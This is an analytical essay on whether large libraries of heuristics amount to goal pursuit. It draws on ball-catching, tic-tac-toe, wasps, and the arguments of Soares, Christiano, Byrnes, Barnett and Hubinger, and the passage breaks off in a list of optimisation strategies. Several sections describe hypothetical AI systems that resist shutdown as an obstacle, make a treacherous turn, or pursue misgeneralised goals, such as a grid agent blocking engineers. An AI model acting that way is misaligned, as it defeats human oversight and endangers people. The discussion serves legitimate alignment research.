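# Whether a large library of narrow heuristics amounts to general goal pursuit

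## Heuristics, libraries of heuristics and the pursuit of goals

A heuristic is a simple rule that works well in one kind of situation and can be followed without understanding why it works. General goal pursuit means reaching a target from many starting points and despite many obstacles, including new ones. A single heuristic looks very different from this. But an AI system could hold thousands or millions of heuristics and a way of picking the right one for each situation, and its results might then be hard to tell from those of a system that models the world, sets a target and works out how to reach it. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems could do serious harm, disagree about whether enough heuristics amount to goal pursuit, and about whether the answer has any bearing on how dangerous such systems are.

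### Catching a ball

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a baseball player running to catch a high ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, and that something "functionally equivalent" to the calculation goes on below consciousness. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) quote this passage in *Homo Heuristicus* and disagree with it. They see no evidence that brains do any such calculation, and they cite experiments in which players relied on several heuristics instead. The simplest is the gaze heuristic, which works once the ball is high up. The player looks at the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. This gets him to the ball even if he ignores its speed, distance and spin, and the wind. Dogs use the same heuristic to catch Frisbees, and bats and dragonflies use it to catch prey.

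The geometry of a closely related rule, the Chapman strategy, explains why so little information is enough. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* sets it out with an imaginary screen in front of the player, onto which the ball projects at height

h = (Y_ball − Y_player) / (X_ball − X_player),

where X is horizontal position and Y is height. If h rises at a steady rate, the ball is on course to meet the player. If the rise speeds up, the ball will pass overhead and he has to back away; if it slows down, the ball will drop short and he has to come forward. So the sign of one acceleration is enough to steer by, at least when air resistance is low.

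The player reaches the landing place without having worked out where it is. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* similarly observes that two catching strategies of this family don't require the fielder to predict where the ball will be, only to move in a certain way relative to how it is moving now. If the gaze heuristic is all he has, the player cannot point to the spot in advance, send a team-mate to it, or look away for two seconds and carry on. A player who had solved the equations could do all three. Dawkins's phrase is therefore right about standing under the ball when it comes down, but not about these other functions.

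Researchers disagree about whether real fielders have only the heuristic. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* reports the view of Chodosh and colleagues that fielders look at the ball, predict where it will land, run there at full speed and wait. A more recent experiment, described in *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025), also favours prediction. Twelve volunteers in virtual-reality headsets saw balls fly towards them from 40 metres away, to land three metres from where they stood. The experimenters made gravity normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker, and varied the ball's size by the same proportions. Under these changes, rules that use only what the eye sees imply different running paths from a model that assumes Earth's gravity and keeps updating a forecast of the landing place. The volunteers' paths matched the forecasting model.

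The study is small, and Aguado and López-Moliner were testing their own model. The ball also vanished for the last tenth of its flight, which gave participants more reason to predict than a fielder has. The study still suggests that human catchers have at least a rudimentary world model alongside any rules of thumb they use. A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions.

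### Many rules and something to choose among them

A heuristic solves one narrow problem. For example, a scout ant that needs to know whether a crack in a rock is large enough for a nest walks around inside it for a fixed time, laying a scent trail. It leaves, then returns and takes a different path, registering how often it meets the old trail. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that nests of half the area produced 1.96 times as many encounters. This rule works well for measuring floor area but is useless for other tasks, so an ant needs many such rules and some way to select which one to use.

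A library of heuristics is a stock of many such rules together with a selector, which picks the rule that applies or strings several together. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, describes a similar idea called the adaptive toolbox, the set of heuristics that an individual or a species can draw on, each of which does well only in environments that suit it. A selector can be very simple. The gut bacterium *E. coli* could be described as having a library of two rules, with chemical sensors as the selector. It either runs straight or tumbles to face a random new direction, and it tumbles less when its sensors register a rising concentration of food.

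Such rules can predict more accurately than methods that use more information. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe one called take-the-best, which guesses which of two things ranks higher, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks yes-or-no cues, such as whether the city has a football team in the top league, starting with the cue that has most often been right. It stops at the first cue on which the cities differ, picks the city with the "yes" and ignores the remaining cues. Across 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately than multiple regression did, although it looked up an average of 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for regression. Regression fitted the known cases more closely, partly by fitting noise that did not recur in the new ones.

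Gigerenzer and Brighton ask which environments suit which rules; they do not conclude that simple rules win everywhere. Because a narrow rule can match or beat a general method in an environment that suits it, we can't infer from a system's good performance that it must be doing something general. The comparison gets more interesting when the environment changes.

### Two ways to play tic-tac-toe

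In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a clear example using two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One uses the minimax algorithm, which considers every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, scores the endings as wins, draws or losses, and plays the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. This is search, which means generating possible actions or plans, scoring them against a goal and choosing the best. The other program looks up its move in a table that lists one for every position. The table need not be large, since nine squares that each hold a cross, a nought or nothing allow at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements. Someone could fill it in by running minimax once on each position and recording the chosen move. The two programs would then choose the same move in every position.

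If the winning rule is reversed, so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program, given the new rule, still plays perfectly. The table program keeps making lines and loses to almost anyone. For Shah, the minimax program is trying to win in the sense that an observer can use this goal to predict what it will do in circumstances it has not met. A familiar worry about advanced AI rests on the same kind of prediction, about a situation the machine's makers may never have tried. A machine that pursues the goal of fetching coffee might stop people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off.

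The minimax program takes the rules of the game as input along with the position, while the table program takes only the position. If we add a second table for the reversed game and a line of code to choose between tables, the two programs match again until the rules change in another way. How far this patching can go depends on how large the tables can be, and philosophers have argued about hypothetical tables large enough to cover every case. Even this small example shows that "equivalent" is ambiguous, with at least three possible meanings.

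*Equivalence in behaviour* is the strictest kind, requiring the same output on every possible input. The tic-tac-toe programs meet this standard if the inputs are only board positions, but not if a change of rules also counts as an input.

Two systems are *equivalent in practice* if they produce the same results in the situations that actually arise. If the rules never change, the table is as good as the search. Likewise, for a player who only has to catch high balls in plain view, the gaze heuristic is equivalent in practice to solving the equations. This equivalence depends on the environment, so a change in the environment can end it even if both systems stay the same.

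*Equivalence in danger* means having the same capacity to cause catastrophic harm, whatever other differences remain. Suppose one burglar understands locks and another has memorised a routine for the most common model. The second burglar fails on every other lock, so the two are far from equivalent in practice, but they are equally dangerous to a bank that uses that model. Two systems could also be equivalent in practice but not in danger, if they gave the same results through years of ordinary use but differed in the one rare situation where a catastrophe is possible. Only equivalence in behaviour, if a system ever achieved it, would by itself establish equivalence in danger.

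Shah argues that an AI system would probably have to accumulate power and resources before it could cause a catastrophe, and that a system optimising for something over the long term has a reason to accumulate them. He regards this accumulation as a consequence of pursuing a goal and doesn't include it in his definition of goal pursuit. A system without goals in his sense could therefore still be dangerous in some other way.

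### The wasp that repeats itself

A common example of a brittle heuristic is the behaviour of the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket as food for her larvae, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in to look around, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is underground, she drags it back to the threshold and goes in to look around again. In the popular version, the experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story repeatedly over thirty years.

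*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to a source that undercuts it. Jean-Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who devised the test, reported forty repetitions in 1879. But he also described wasps of the same species in another colony, which after two or three rounds seized the cricket by the antennae and took it straight into the burrow. Fabre treated these as exceptional families, and writers who passed the story on left them out. *The Science of Life*, a popular work of 1931 by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, did mention that the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham had got a different result. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge, who appears to have taken the story from that book, omitted both the Peckhams and Fabre's name from the version that Hofstadter and Dennett later quoted.

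The later tests that Keijzer collects had mixed results. The Peckhams' wasp took her prey straight in after four removals on each of two days and after seven on another. Around 1940, Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from a related wasp before she gave up the routine. Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from yet another species. In the most systematic study, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey to 15 different positions around the burrow for each of 31 wasps. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

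The repetition may also serve a purpose. Teschner pointed out that some of these wasps use the trip inside to turn round, and Brockmann thought the routine was almost certainly an adaptation to prey that jams easily in the tunnel. The situation also arises in nature, since caterpillars slide away from the entrance on sandy slopes. One of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar that way six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it in the middle, dragged it above the hole, and braked it with her legs while she turned.

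Baerends explained both the looping and the escape by a hierarchy of internal states. Each state allows one group of actions and blocks others, so a wasp whose routine keeps failing can switch to another action in the same group. In this report's terms, the hierarchy is a library with a layered selector. Because such a library can get out of the loop, a wasp's escape is weak evidence that she represents a goal and searches for ways to reach it. The loop is also weak evidence for the popular moral, since ten of 31 wasps broke out of it and twelve did not. The story is roughly half right about wasps, but it still clearly illustrates how a library *might* fail in unfamiliar conditions, meaning situations unlike those that training (or, for a wasp, evolution) prepared it for.

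### Inner structure or behaviour

Some accounts define goal pursuit by a system's internal workings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally over possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Results alone do not make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but only its designer ran a search. Plants, on this account, merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. The tic-tac-toe table is not an optimizer either, since all the searching took place before the game, when somebody filled in the entries.

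A structural definition is attractive because it supports predictions. An optimizer computes its behaviour from its objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expect it to keep pursuing that objective when conditions change, as the minimax program does when the rules change. They concede in a footnote, though, that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. Shah says it is neither. A program can search for actions whose names begin with the letter A, but calling that a goal would tell us little. As evidence that search is not necessary, he cites humans, many of whom pursue goals although no goal is built into the brain for choosing actions. Hubinger and colleagues instead use humans as their example of goal-directed optimisation in the brain, which they say is how people can do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers. Because two careful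 accounts classify humans in opposite ways, the structural test is not yet one that a third party could simply apply.

The other family of answers depends only on what a system does. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for instance, uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, to mean reliably steering towards an outcome despite obstacles, with no claim about inner states. It is hard to keep such definitions from covering everything. Hubinger and colleagues define a "behavioural objective" as whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimise, and note that even a brick arguably has one, namely behaving exactly like that brick. Shah wants to exclude such empty goals but admits that he does not know how to draw the line in theory.

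Matt MacDermott and co-authors offered a more exact definition of goal-directedness in 2024. They call a decision goal-directed with respect to a measure of value to the extent that an observer predicts it well by supposing that it optimises that measure. A mouse in a maze is least goal-directed towards cheese if it turns left and right at random, and most goal-directed if it always takes the uniquely best step towards the cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) takes this definition as its main target.

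Rajcic and Søgaard's objections begin with odd cases, such as a maze with no cheese, where every path is equally good and random wandering therefore counts as optimal. MacDermott's definition gives the mouse a score of zero there, but zero is also the highest score available because every possible behaviour ties. They also object that the mouse's path may fit goals described at different levels of detail equally well, such as "get this piece of cheese", "get any cheese" and "stop being hungry". With a second mouse, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that the definition measures how well a formal model of an agent fits the system, and that it cannot reveal an objective property of the system.

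A defender can accept most of this. Engineers use models that fit well without asking whether the models capture an essence, and Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating the measures as one tool among others. The objection is stronger for libraries of heuristics. A fielder who uses the gaze heuristic and a fielder who solves equations both go where the ball lands, so a measure of fit gives them similar scores unless someone changes the conditions.

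Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not solve the problem, because different systems can realise the same goal in quite different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This result is rather weak, because many different weight settings can compute the same function, which makes raw weights hard to read. A network's activity while it works on a task may still carry information about its goal, even if a classifier can't find that information in the weights.

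Researchers now try to combine the two approaches and observe how a system responds when they disturb it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) places a language model agent in a fully visible grid world. It first tests the agent's capability, since an agent that keeps failing may lack the skill rather than the goal. It then alters the grid in ways that leave the task equally hard, on the reasoning that these changes should make no difference to an agent pursuing a goal, and adds tasks with several goals. Finally, it uses probes trained on the model's internal activity to look for a map of the surroundings and a multi-step plan.

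*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, describes a graded test by Chiappetta and Mahari that measures how stable a system's goal is when someone tries to redirect it. A system at the lowest level is purely reactive and represents no goal, while one at the next level can restate its goal but is easy to redirect. A large library of heuristics with a good selector would be hard to place on this scale, because it might resist redirection very well without representing a goal anywhere.

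The 2026 proposal *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* calls for tests by intervention that would distinguish the appearance of a goal from mechanisms that store and stabilise information about one. Tic-tac-toe illustrates what such a test could look for. A minimax program contains a line of code that scores three in a row as a win, and changing that line changes all the program's play to match. A lookup table of moves has no such line, so changing its play means rewriting the entries one by one. A trained neural network has no labelled lines, so a researcher would first have to find a candidate for the stored goal, then alter it and see whether behaviour changes accordingly across many tasks or only in the one where the candidate was found.

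## The view that reliable results are what matters

Someone whose only concern is catastrophe may see no need to look for a stored goal inside a network. A machine that reaches its target whatever stands in the way endangers anyone in the way, whether it works by planning or by a million narrow rules. Nate Soares gave an argument that leads to this view in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). He was responding to people who saw that language models did not seem to want much and asked when the researchers who had expected goal-seeking machines would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also still bad at long tasks, that these were more or less the same fact, and that he expected the ability and the wanting to arrive together.

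### The argument from obstacles

Soares has in mind long tasks with no ready recipe, such as a large engineering project of a new kind, or a series of novels in which the early books foreshadow the later ones. They take place in a world that is too large to observe in full and keeps producing surprises. On a bridge project, for example, a supplier may go bankrupt, a flood may wash out the foundations, and a new law may forbid the chosen steel. To finish the bridge, a system must find a way past every obstacle and return each time to the same target, because it would never finish if it drifted to a different target after each setback.

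This persistence is what Soares means by wanting in the behaviourist sense. He illustrates it with a blender, an example he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the institute where Soares works. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out its oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might well talk about its goals without knowing anything about its insides. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees and can be limited to a narrow domain. A chess program that wins however its opponent plays, for example, is steering the board towards checkmate.

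Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target the system keeps returning to need not be the one its developers trained it for. His example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admired them. In ancestral conditions those wants led to descendants. The invention of birth control showed that people had never been steering towards descendants as such. Soares thinks that an AI will similarly end up pursuing a mix of things that accompanied the intended target during training, and that an exact match is very unlikely. The human case shows that such a mismatch can happen, but it is weaker evidence of how often to expect one, because nobody was inspecting early humans and adjusting the selection pressure in response, as developers can with a model.

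The danger comes from combining the two claims. Suppose that after training, the system takes on harder problems and turns out to be pursuing neither what its developers trained it for nor what they asked for. Soares argues that by then they have built something that excels at noticing what has gone wrong with a plan and finding a way to proceed anyway, so it would treat their attempt to switch it off as another obstacle to get around.

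### Two claims about libraries

This argument doesn't depend on how the machine works. Although Soares doesn't discuss libraries of heuristics, his definition of wanting covers them. A library that kept steering towards an outcome despite as many obstacles as a planner could handle would want that outcome in his sense, and would be as dangerous as the planner. We can call this the *danger claim*.

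Soares and Yudkowsky also claim that training that rewards success on varied and difficult tasks will tend to replace a library of narrow rules with something more general. If this *training claim* is right, the danger claim hardly matters, because the most capable systems will not be libraries. Otherwise, the case that the inner difference is irrelevant rests entirely on the danger claim.

The argument from obstacles supports the danger claim only in a conditional form, that a library is as dangerous as a planner if it steers as reliably. The 2023 essay offers little support for the training claim beyond the remark that it is hard to imagine a skilled and persistent planner with no strong optimisation inside it.

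The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Suppose the bridge-building system is a library with excellent rules for bankrupt suppliers, floods and changes in the law, but no rule for a person trying to switch it off. It keeps finishing bridges and seems as persistent as any planner, but a person can easily switch it off. A planner with a good world model could predict that it can't finish the bridge if it is switched off, so its ordinary search for ways to finish would include ways to avoid being switched off. The two systems are equivalent in practice at building bridges, but they differ in how dangerous they are. The internal difference matters because it helps predict which new obstacles a system will overcome, and an attempt to switch it off may well be new.

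### From thermostats to street maps

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the training claim in *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a gradual progression from very simple mechanisms to planning, starting with a rock rolling down a mountain. The rock does not want anything, but if it kept changing course to avoid ravines where it would get stuck, its behaviour would begin to look like wanting.

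A thermostat has a little of this quality. It turns on the heating below 70°F and the cooling above 74°F, which keeps a house within that range in most weather. The simplest kind uses a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and trips a switch, and it stores no number for the temperature. A thermostat cannot predict the effects of its actions, compare actions, or learn. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will keep running the heater however hot the house gets.

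Yudkowsky and Soares use the *Sphex* wasp as an example of animal reflexes, and they allow that the wasps that broke out of the loop may only have had a higher-level rule for skipping steps. A spider might have fifty thousand neurons for everything it does, so they suppose that its recipe for a web consists largely of fixed instructions. They suggest that a beaver's much larger brain has room for a broad aim, such as stopping a leak, and for choosing among ways to achieve it. If the first twigs it picks up are rotten and snap, the beaver can come to expect the same of similar twigs and fetch different ones. They admit that they are speculating and are not experts on beavers.

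In their best argument for the training claim, Yudkowsky and Soares compare two drivers. One memorises the turns for each trip, while the other learns the street map and works out her own routes. They say that the memoriser's knowledge will carry over to new trips much more slowly, and a rough count shows why. A town with 100 destinations has 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible trips, each with its own list of turns. If every destination is a junction where four streets meet, the map has only about 100 × 4 / 2 = 200 streets. Doubling the size of the town roughly quadruples the number of trips but only doubles the number of streets. If the council closes a street, the memoriser loses every route that used it, whereas the other driver crosses out one street and plans again.

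A training process that keeps setting new trips and rewards arrival will therefore tend to favour the map, but how strongly depends on the trips. A bus driver on a single route gains almost nothing from a map, and a narrow rule such as take-the-best can even beat a more general method where conditions suit it. Comparing the map with 9,900 separate lists also overstates its advantage, because a sensible memoriser would learn rules that serve many trips at once, such as taking the ring road to anywhere in the north. A few hundred of these might get her nearly everywhere, so the map and a well-organised library of rules are much more closely matched.

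Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a system can move from memorising to planning in small steps that each bring some benefit. They argue that if extra flexibility had been useless below the human level, mice would have kept spider-sized brains and saved the energy. This is good evidence that the benefits of larger brains outweighed the energy they used, but weaker evidence about what the extra neurons do, since they could also hold a larger stock of reflexes and a better way of choosing among them.

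Soares gave another reason to expect general methods in an older comment, which a reader quoted in the discussion under his 2023 essay. He asks us to imagine writing out in advance everything a biologist should do in a series of experiments. The plan would have to branch at every possible result and would soon become too large to store. Its author would also have to make sense of every surprising result that might occur, and work out the new theories each one would call for. Reasoning during the experiments in effect compresses this plan, because the biologist then only has to make sense of the results that do occur.

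The point is convincing against a complete plan written beforehand, but weaker against a library that responds to each situation as it arises. The fielder using the gaze heuristic, for example, doesn't need a plan for the ball's whole flight. However, the library still has to contain a suitable response to whatever the experiments turn up, and it is least likely to have one when a result calls for a new theory.

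### A goal that comes from the prompt

Paul Christiano, who founded the AI safety non-profit Alignment Research Center, objected to the 2023 essay in its comments. He considers a model that is good at answering which action would produce the most X. The model will suggest ways around obstacles, and if someone connects it to tools that carry out its suggestions, it will often achieve X. If it answers just as well when someone asks about Y instead, it has shown that it can predict what actions lead to, but not that it wants X or anything else. In Christiano's view, the system would show the kind of wanting that matters for AI risk if it kept pursuing X after someone had asked for Y.

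He accuses Soares of switching between two meanings of "wanting". If it just means proposing good strategies that adapt to obstacles, then a system that completes a long task wants the result by definition, but its user can change what it wants by typing a different prompt. The arguments for AI risk rely on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. So Soares cannot establish wanting in the mild sense and then conclude that the system will undermine its developers' tests and safety measures.

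A defender of Soares replied that a goal is still a goal when it comes from a prompt. Soares had claimed that long-task ability goes with wanting, not that the wanting is hidden and uncontrollable. The defender thought people should settle that claim first, then argue separately about whether they will be able to see and control what future systems want. The defender agreed that developers would be in fairly good shape if they could keep reading a system's real reasoning as it reached and passed human-level ability.

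Some of this disagreement is about where the system begins and ends. A developer can put a model inside a loop where a short program prompts it for the next step towards a target, carries out the step, reports the result and prompts it again. The model on its own only answers questions, but the loop as a whole keeps returning to its target and easily fits Soares's definition. One critic compared the model in such a loop to an employee who thinks only about today's work while a manager looks after the long term. He said training could keep it that way if, on a six-month project, people rated each hour of the model's work by how promising it looked and never rewarded the final outcome. The model might then learn to aim for the rater's approval within the hour, which is less dangerous than aiming for an outcome six months away.

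The same critic conceded that this safeguard would weaken if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the results it gets. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so the concession matters more now than it did in 2023.

By Christiano's test, a library can look strongly attached to a goal merely because it can't pursue another. In the loop, the target is in the prompt, where a person can read and replace it, but a library may have no single place where its target is written. The lookup table from the tic-tac-toe example keeps making lines of three after the rules change, whatever anyone asks of it, so it looks more attached to its goal than the minimax program does. Christiano's test therefore needs to be paired with a test of ability, to separate systems that keep pursuing X because they can't do Y from systems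 that could do Y and still pursue X. Only the second kind is likely to find clever ways around people who want Y.

Christiano is right that the mild sense of wanting does not by itself establish danger. The defender also has a fair reply, but it involves conceding that much of the argument about danger has yet to be made. A goal that the user chose may not be safe either, since the coffee-fetching machine that resists being switched off is doing what its owner asked. It is easy to change a prompt before the task begins. Halfway through, the system already has a target. It may treat an instruction to stop as its new target or as an obstacle to the old one, and we can't tell which from either definition of wanting.

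### Byrnes's three ways out

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviewed Soares's essay for a vote on the best posts of 2023. He thinks its main insight is important but not at all new. Language models don't try hard to accomplish long-term goals on their own, which relieves people who worry about AI but disappoints investors who want an AI that can found and run companies as well as Jeff Bezos. Those investors want the problem fixed, and as developers succeed in fixing it, the worried people lose their reason for relief.

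Byrnes nevertheless voted against including the essay, partly because it doesn't mention the known reasons for hope. He lists three, which he offers as possible in principle:

- An AI could want to complete a long task and also want to act with integrity and be helpful. If the second want is strong enough, it wins when the two conflict, as it does in many people.
- Developers could build the AI's wanting in such a way that it doesn't extend, in unfamiliar conditions, to making a treacherous turn look attractive. A treacherous turn is a switch from cooperating with people to acting against them once the AI is able to succeed. Byrnes thinks this idea is sound but doubts that it is practical.
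- People could decline to build AIs that accomplish long tasks on their own, and instead keep a human involved or use AIs that only answer questions.

Another commenter had already questioned the last of these, arguing that agents are useful and not very hard to build, so people will quickly turn any question-answering system into one.

The second way out is the most interesting for this report because it contradicts the view that the inner difference is irrelevant. Byrnes describes two systems that complete the same long tasks equally well but differ internally, so that only one would turn on its developers given the chance. Soares could reply that the safe system wants the outcome less, or wants something slightly different, because it does not pursue the outcome when its developers are the obstacle. That reply preserves his definition, but it also means that nobody can tell from a record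 of completed tasks how much a system wants an outcome, since the record may not include the one situation in which the two systems differ. Examining their internals might then be the only safe way to find out.

### How much is definition, and what a test could settle

Soares calls the link between long-task ability and wanting almost tautological, and says that to imagine the ability without the wanting is to imagine a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. These differ, because an extreme surprise could happen. But if "long task" means a task full of unforeseen obstacles, and "wanting" means reaching the target despite them, then a system that reliably completes such tasks wants the results by definition, and no observation could show otherwise.

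The definition has changed slightly since 2023. In *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares include *anticipating* obstacles in what they mean by wanting. A thermostat only reacts, whereas a library could contain rules that act before trouble comes, as a squirrel does when it stores nuts. But anticipating a new kind of trouble seems to require something like a world model. The more weight the definition gives to anticipation, the fewer libraries will satisfy it, so the danger claim will apply to fewer of them.

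It is also unclear whether every impressive long task involves such obstacles. One commenter suggested that a large enough network might design a rocket in a single pass, as current models often answer a question, and leave human engineers to build prototypes and correct the specification. He attributed to Yudkowsky the view that this is implausible because design requires trying an idea, seeing it fail and changing course. Christiano made a similar complaint about foreshadowing, which a writer or an AI can do by deciding what will happen, noting it down, and then writing the earlier chapters with the note to hand. He asked Soares to name a task that AI systems would be unable to do before they wanted things. Another critic went further and predicted, with a date, that AIs would manage long tasks without general goals. One reader objected that nobody yet understands the difference between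 a tool and an agent well enough to bet on it. If so, it is hard to see how Soares could be confident that the models of 2023 did not want things.

Several parts of the argument can still be tested, and the tests are easier to run now that AI systems complete much longer tasks than they did in 2023. To address Christiano's objection, researchers could give one system a series of prompts with conflicting targets, after checking that it can reach each of them, and see whether any target persists across prompts. To test Soares's second claim, they could train a system where two targets always coincide, then separate them and observe which one it pursues.

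Researchers need to test separately whether agents that overcome ordinary obstacles also work around people. They could give agents a long task, introduce faults such as a missing file or an expired password, and in some runs add an operator who tells the agent to stop. If the agents that cope best with the faults also work around the operator most often, that would support Soares's conclusion. If the two abilities are unrelated, a system can want things in his sense and still let people switch it off.

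## The view that heuristics can be dangerous without pursuing a goal

Soares's argument that a library of heuristics is as dangerous as a planner applies only if the library steers as reliably. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that a less reliable library could still do serious harm, because running the wrong routine well would be enough.

Barnett objected to the structural definition of an optimiser, which requires internal search. He preferred to focus on *malign generalisation*, where a system learns one task in training but does something else in use, with results so bad that its makers would rather it had failed completely. A commenter asked for a realistic example without internal search, and pointed out that the 9/11 attackers must have planned. Barnett replied that most human action is not like that, but conceded that he had not argued his point well enough, and later gave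 an example.

### The red-seeking lander

Barnett's switch-case agent is a switch statement inside a loop. A switch statement is code that checks which of several cases holds and runs the instructions for that case. On each pass through the loop, the agent reads its sensors, classifies the world as being in state 1, state 2 and so on, and runs the action sequence for that state. The agent is a library of action sequences with a selector, and it never compares two possible actions.

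He imagines such an agent learning to fly a simulated lunar lander. What makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, but in training every pad is also red. The agent gets its reward for landing on pads, and its rules come to depend on the colour:

- If there is red ground to the left, run the left thruster at 45% and the right thruster at 50%.
- If there is red ground to the right, run the left thruster at 50% and the right thruster at 45%.
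- If there is red ground directly below, run both at 35%.

As long as pads are red, these rules are equivalent in practice to a planner that aims for the flags. If the agent flies somewhere with blue pads and a red crater, it competently guides itself into the crater. Barnett admits that "catastrophically" may be too strong a word for a safe landing in a crater, and suggests picturing a vehicle that veers into the crater instead.

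The digger wasp in the popular story fails by getting stuck. The lander's piloting, however, still works, and better piloting makes the lander more likely to end up in the crater.

Barnett thinks it is misleading to say that the lander mistakes the crater for a pad, because this suggests that more knowledge would correct the error. The lander located the red ground correctly, but its makers didn't want it to go there. We could equally well say that its goal is to reach red ground, but neither description corresponds to anything in the three rules. A sharper camera would let it find the crater from further away. A perfect map of every flag on the moon would make no difference, because no rule mentions flags. Further training could change the rules, but only on landscapes where some red ground has no flags or some flagged ground isn't red.

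*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about systems that do plan. A better model of the consequences of their actions should reduce their blunders. But if the part that scores outcomes is biased, a better model also makes them more competent at reaching the wrong outcomes.

### Routines that search

An agent with three thruster rules is harmless, but Barnett argues that the same kind of loop could become highly competent, because nothing limits how complicated its routines are. One routine might prove a theorem and another might compute the fastest route to Paris. Some could run powerful searches, so the agent need not lose out to rivals that use search for every task. The outer loop could still misjudge the situation and call the wrong routine.

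Suppose such an agent runs a national power grid and has an excellent routine for cutting off a region under cyberattack. In training, sudden surges in demand always came from attacks. The first severe heatwave brings a surge, and the agent cuts the region off. Because the routine is good at stopping attackers from reconnecting the region, it also stops the engineers from doing so. People could die even though the agent had no goal beyond the end of the routine.

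One commenter objected that computing a route to Paris is itself a search, so Barnett had not described an agent that works without search. The commenter sketched an agent that cries when it is in pain, grins at attractive mates, and otherwise searches for the action likely to yield the most grandchildren. The two lines of code that make it cry and grin would hardly stop anyone from calling it an optimiser. Barnett answered that the search in his example is a tool, and that the fault lies in the loop that calls it. The commenter agreed, having misread him as describing agents with no search at all.

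Barnett has the stronger argument about where the fault lies, because engineers could inspect the grid agent's search for ways to reroute power and find nothing wrong with it. But his answer relies on routines that search, so the agent is no longer evidence that narrow rules alone could become powerful enough to be dangerous.

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the paper that set out the structural definition, saw the switch-case agent as ordinary optimisation with a piecewise objective, in which the agent pursues one thing in state 1 and another in state 2. Barnett asked him to consider a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Saying that this person maximises the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails only repeats the instructions. By the same method, we could say that a calculator maximises the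 probability of displaying whatever its code makes it display.

A tool built to find one objective and a search serving it may find neither when inspecting a switch-case agent's network. Hubinger replied that a switch statement is easy to read, and that the optimisation would still do most of the difficult computation. He worried more about systems whose objective and optimisation keep changing each other, which he thought happens in people.

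Whether Barnett's objection succeeds depends on the number of cases, and it does succeed for large libraries. Anyone reading the lander's three rules would notice the word "red". With a million nested cases, the piecewise objective would be about as long as the program, and calling it an objective would not help anyone predict what the agent will do next.

Hubinger has a stronger case when he says that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk need optimisation somewhere, although he was still quite uncertain about it. Barnett answers that routines can be arbitrarily complex, but his case that his agent could compete relies on routines that search. Even if every dangerous system contains a search, the harm need not come from a search with the wrong objective.

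Another commenter's comparison of three prisoners helps show what search adds. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives much like Carol but spends an hour a day working on a breakout. If the prison has five independent layers of security that each hold 90% of the time, Carol stays in with probability 1 − 0.1⁵ = 99.999%. Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once, so the architect has to treat him like Alice. The grid agent's outer loop is more like Carol. It does harm when circumstances happen to line up, and independent safeguards defend well against that.

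### From lookup tables to search

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski doubts that there is a clean line between search and its alternatives. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* he describes a range of strategies, which we can illustrate by finding the lowest point of the curve y = x² − 6x + 10:

- Brute-force search computes y for thousands of values of x and keeps the best.
- Heuristic search tries a few widely spaced values, then looks more closely around the most promising one.
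- Newton's method uses the slope and curvature to jump towards the answer, and repeats the jump if necessary.
- Calculus gives the answer directly, since the slope, 2x − 6, is zero at x = 3.
- A decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the curve and returns an approximate answer.
- A lookup table has the number 3 stored next to this curve.

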